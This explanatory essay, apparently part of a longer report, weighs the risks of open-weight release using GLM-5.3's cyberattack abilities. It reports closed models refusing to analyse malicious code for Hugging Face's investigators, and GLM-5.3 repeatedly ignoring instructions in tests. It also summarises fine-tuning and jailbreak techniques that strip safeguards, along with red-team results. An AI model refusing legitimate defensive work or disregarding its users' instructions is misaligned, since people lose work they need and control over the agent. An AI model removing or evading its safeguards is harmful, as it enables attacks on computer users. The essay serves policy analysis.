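But other testers also found a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

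An exploit is only part of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would also have to get people to visit the site. So the tests show that GLM-5.3 can do some of the most skilled work in an attack, but not how many more attacks will succeed because of it.

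### Removing the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and companies that run models as a service usually add filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people with the weights can leave out the filters and undo any refusals with enough further training. People have already shared thousands of language models altered in this way. Modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

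Removing safeguards can be cheap. Vonk puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, and many people wouldn't need to spend that much. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on, but Anthropic chose the techniques, and a determined attacker would try others that might work.

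Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers who adapt an open agent to their own subject may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Closed models have the same weakness. People trick them into giving harmful answers, and researchers have removed safeguards from some of them through the companies' own fine-tuning services. But a company that discovers this can correct the fault or close the account.

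Another objection is that few people have the hardware to run or retrain the largest models. Tse and colleagues accept this and expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. But they also point out that one skilled group can remove the safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

### What agents add

A chatbot without safeguards can explain how to attack a computer, but a person has to carry out the attack. An agent can carry out much of the attack alone. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes the Cambridge computer scientist Hanna Foerster, who thinks much of the danger comes from the harness and the systems around the model.

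Agents need little supervision. Vonk describes an Anthropic researcher who had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Attackers can also keep trying. At GLM-5.3's rate of 50 successes in 410 attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 73% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because repeated attempts at the much harder bugs would keep failing. But each failure uses only computing time, and an attacker with enough hardware can run many copies at once.

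In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects attackers to use open-weight agents to write malware, find unknown vulnerabilities and run long scams with little human involvement. The provider of a closed service could see an attacker's requests and suspend the account, but no provider can see what attackers do with an agent on their own computers.

Well-meaning users could also cause damage. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. An agent that does this might delete the wrong files while unsupervised, and an improved version would help only users who installed it. Limited permissions and sandboxes protect well-meaning users well, whether or not the model is open, but they don't stop attackers, who set their own permissions.

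### Release can't be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it couldn't remove the copies people already have.

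The argument from irreversibility is based on the fact that a developer who waits can still release the model later, but can't withdraw it once it is out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and three months of testing would settle the question. Waiting is worthwhile if a tenth of the harm the model might do is greater than three months of its benefits.

The argument for staged release depends on the developer learning something by waiting, so it doesn't justify holding a model back for years without testing it. It also depends on nobody else releasing an equivalent model in the meantime.

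The permanence of a release is also one of its benefits. Vonk, who often argues for running models at home, values such models because nobody can take them away, raise their price or quietly change them. He recognises that GLM-5.3 is dangerous for the same reason. Researchers also need this permanence, because they can't rerun an experiment on a closed model once the company has retired it.

The harm from a release may also fade. The weights remain available, but the model has fewer vulnerabilities to exploit as people patch their software. A model that was dangerous in 2026 might be much less dangerous in 2029, at least for attacks on computers.

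### Marginal risk

The argument lacks a premise about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond the harm people could already do with existing tools. If *H*₁ is the expected harm when a developer releases a model and *H*₀ is the expected harm when it doesn't, the marginal risk is *H*₁ − *H*₀. *H*₀ is never zero, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and older models.

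How much GLM-5.3 adds depends on which tools we compare it with. It seems to add little compared with the best closed models, since the best open models trail closed ones by only a few months, but it adds a lot compared with earlier open-weight models.

To judge what an open release adds for attackers, it is usually better to compare it with earlier open models than with closed ones. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them, and concludes that companies should offer their closed models widely. But if attackers avoid closed models, we learn little about what an open release adds by comparing it with a stronger closed model. Tse and colleagues nevertheless scale their precautions by comparing a model with the closed frontier, and recommend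 only light measures for models well below it.

The marginal risk of a release also shrinks when another developer publishes a similar model. If that would happen within four months, withholding the weights prevents at most four months of extra harm. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so withholding a frontier model's weights seems to delay open access to similar capabilities by months rather than years.

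Delaying a release by a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders who had early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The same delay would help less against biological weapons, since people can't protect themselves from a new disease by installing an update.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can also hide a growing risk. If every release makes attacks 10% more harmful than the last, each increase looks tolerable, but ten releases multiply the harm by 2.6. Tse and colleagues warn about this and recommend reviewing the cumulative trend.

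*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, decided in July to release its model Inkling after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. That was reasonable for Inkling, which is not among the strongest models. But a company that applied the same test after August could release another model as dangerous as GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3 would then be one of the existing models used for comparison. Thinking Machines does say that passing the test is not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

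### Black October

A few weeks before October's wave of vulnerabilities, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been more attacks but no disaster, and the world would have been "more or less fine." As evidence, Lambert pointed out that little had visibly changed in the month or so since GLM-5.3's weights came out.

A rush of newly disclosed critical vulnerabilities, including one in GitLab, then became known as "Black October". Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, also paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. On October 30, Lambert largely stood by the earlier claim, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

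None of this shows how much harm GLM-5.3 has done. The month may have been quiet only because attackers were still preparing. Disclosures may have risen because defenders were finding more flaws, which is what supporters of open models would hope for. When attackers run a model on their own computers, no provider has records of which model they used. So far the public evidence looks more like the acceleration Lambert described than a collapse of basic infrastructure, but it covers only two months.

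### The case for releasing weights

Defenders sometimes need a model that they can run and modify themselves. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried closed commercial models from American companies, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code because their safeguards treated Hugging Face as an attacker. It then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall reports.

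Companies could avoid this by giving trusted defenders special access, and some do. But Foerster says that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get, and the victim of an attack in progress may not have time to apply.

Saxe gives further reasons to think defenders gain more than attackers. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can search their own software for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so better tools change less for them.

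This argument is stronger for finding flaws than for fixing them. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn thinks AI can now find and fix vulnerabilities faster than people can, and that the hard part left is deploying the fixes. A hospital with old equipment may take months to install an update, and an attacker with an open-weight agent can exploit the flaw until it does.

Restrictions also concentrate power. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers this the clearest argument for open models. If only a few companies have the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Supervised access for researchers doesn't solve this problem, because the company still chooses whom to admit.

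Limiting open models may also reduce outside scrutiny more than it reduces the danger. Anyone with the hardware can test GLM-5.3's weights without asking Z.ai. If Z.ai had kept the weights secret, the model would still have the same abilities, but outsiders could have examined them only on Z.ai's terms. Even with open weights, though, outsiders can't see what people do with their copies.

The effect of a restriction also depends on who obeys it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that nobody can recall a downloaded model but argues that an American ban would leave open-weight models to Chinese developers, whose models may be more dangerous. Saxe worries that most AI in democracies could run on models that China indirectly controls and that execute commands on important servers. Saxe considers this a greater risk than attackers using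 American open models.

These are good arguments against a ban in one country, but they are much weaker against a developer who delays a release for a few months to test a model and warn software makers. They would also be much weaker if the United States and China agreed on common limits, which Saxe thinks is unrealistic.

### Who profits

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free weights compete with them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, and Nvidia sells the processors that run them. Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models. Z.ai employees helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. *when guardrails go wrong* accuses closed-model companies of lobbying to hamper their open competitors.

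jyn notes that Anthropic has a financial motive but still thinks the company is right about GLM-5.3. That motive is a reason to look for independent evidence. The evidence on the model's abilities is fairly good, because the US government's testing centre (CAISI) and Japan's institute also found them unusually strong for an open model, and neither sells models. The figures on how easily people can get past the safeguards come only from Anthropic.

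### Making weights safer to release

Some developers and researchers look for ways to publish weights without the most dangerous abilities. The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

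Filtering doesn't always work. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, possibly because of how the developers did it. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, and less well when they target a narrow topic or a tendency such as complying with harmful requests.

When filtering harmful material out of the training data works, its effect lasts longer than safeguards added after training. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which filtered models were much harder to retrain for harm. Someone with enough of the removed material could still eventually teach it to the model.

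An agent that can search the web may find the material that its developer filtered out of its training data. Filtering also works poorly for cybersecurity, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and any company that wants to sell a good coding agent has a strong reason to do the same.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards hard to remove from weights that people already have, but the results have been poor. Tse and colleagues report that attackers can often undo current methods with little further training, and that flawed tests have made some of these methods look stronger than they were. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models have tended to hide it instead. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues think such methods can at most make tampering take a lot of resources.

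Researchers have also tried to store a dangerous ability in a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the release. So far they have shown this only in small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated that at frontier scale.

In worst-case testing, a developer tries to train its own model to be as dangerous as possible before release, as an attacker might. The developer can learn from this what others might do with the model, but the testing doesn't make the model safer. Thinking Machines did worst-case testing on Inkling, in addition to its ordinary tests and tests by four outside organisations.

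The result of a worst-case test depends on how hard the developer tries, as GLM-5.2 shows. In July, when the model's weights were already public, CAISI judged its cyber capabilities well below those of the strongest closed American models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Another group with the same skill and computing power could presumably have done something similar with the public weights. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have needed to account for this possibility, which an ordinary test of the finished model could not do.

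Such tests also go out of date. A year later, better training methods and harnesses can draw more capability from the same weights, which the developer can no longer withdraw.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gradually opens a model to more people and can stop at any stage before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines suggests starting with monitored access through an API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, or access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too dangerous to release today might become safe to release once defences improve.

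Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but anyone given access could misuse it. Each stage of a release therefore has to include few enough people that access can be controlled, and be short enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could cope. The developer has to assess altered versions too, because safeguards may not hold after release.

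The framework requires an overall judgement on these four points, with no numerical limit, and acknowledges that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company under commercial pressure could therefore call its model yellow when an outsider would call it red.

They present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, although they don't say which zone it was in. Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. noze's *GLM-5.3* records when the weights followed:

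| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and its programme for selected partners |
| August 25 | Z.ai publishes the weights, three days before its own deadline |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its report |

The restricted stage lasted eleven days. Z.ai's partners may have learned something useful in that time, but both of the outside assessments in the table came out after the weights. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their only source is Z.ai's August 14 announcement, which could describe only what the company planned to do.

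Mythos Preview is better evidence that restricted access can help, because trusted defenders had months to use it to look for vulnerabilities. But Anthropic never published the model's weights, and the count of 10,000 vulnerabilities found comes from Anthropic itself. Finding them also protects people only after someone has fixed them and users have installed the fixes.

No developer has yet shown that a long staged release of a frontier open-weight model reduces harm. Competition makes it hard to try, because a rival may publish a similar model before the early stages are over. Longer stages would probably require an agreement between developers or governments. Hedlin argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both were developing frontier open-weight models, because each would then be accepting limits on its own models.
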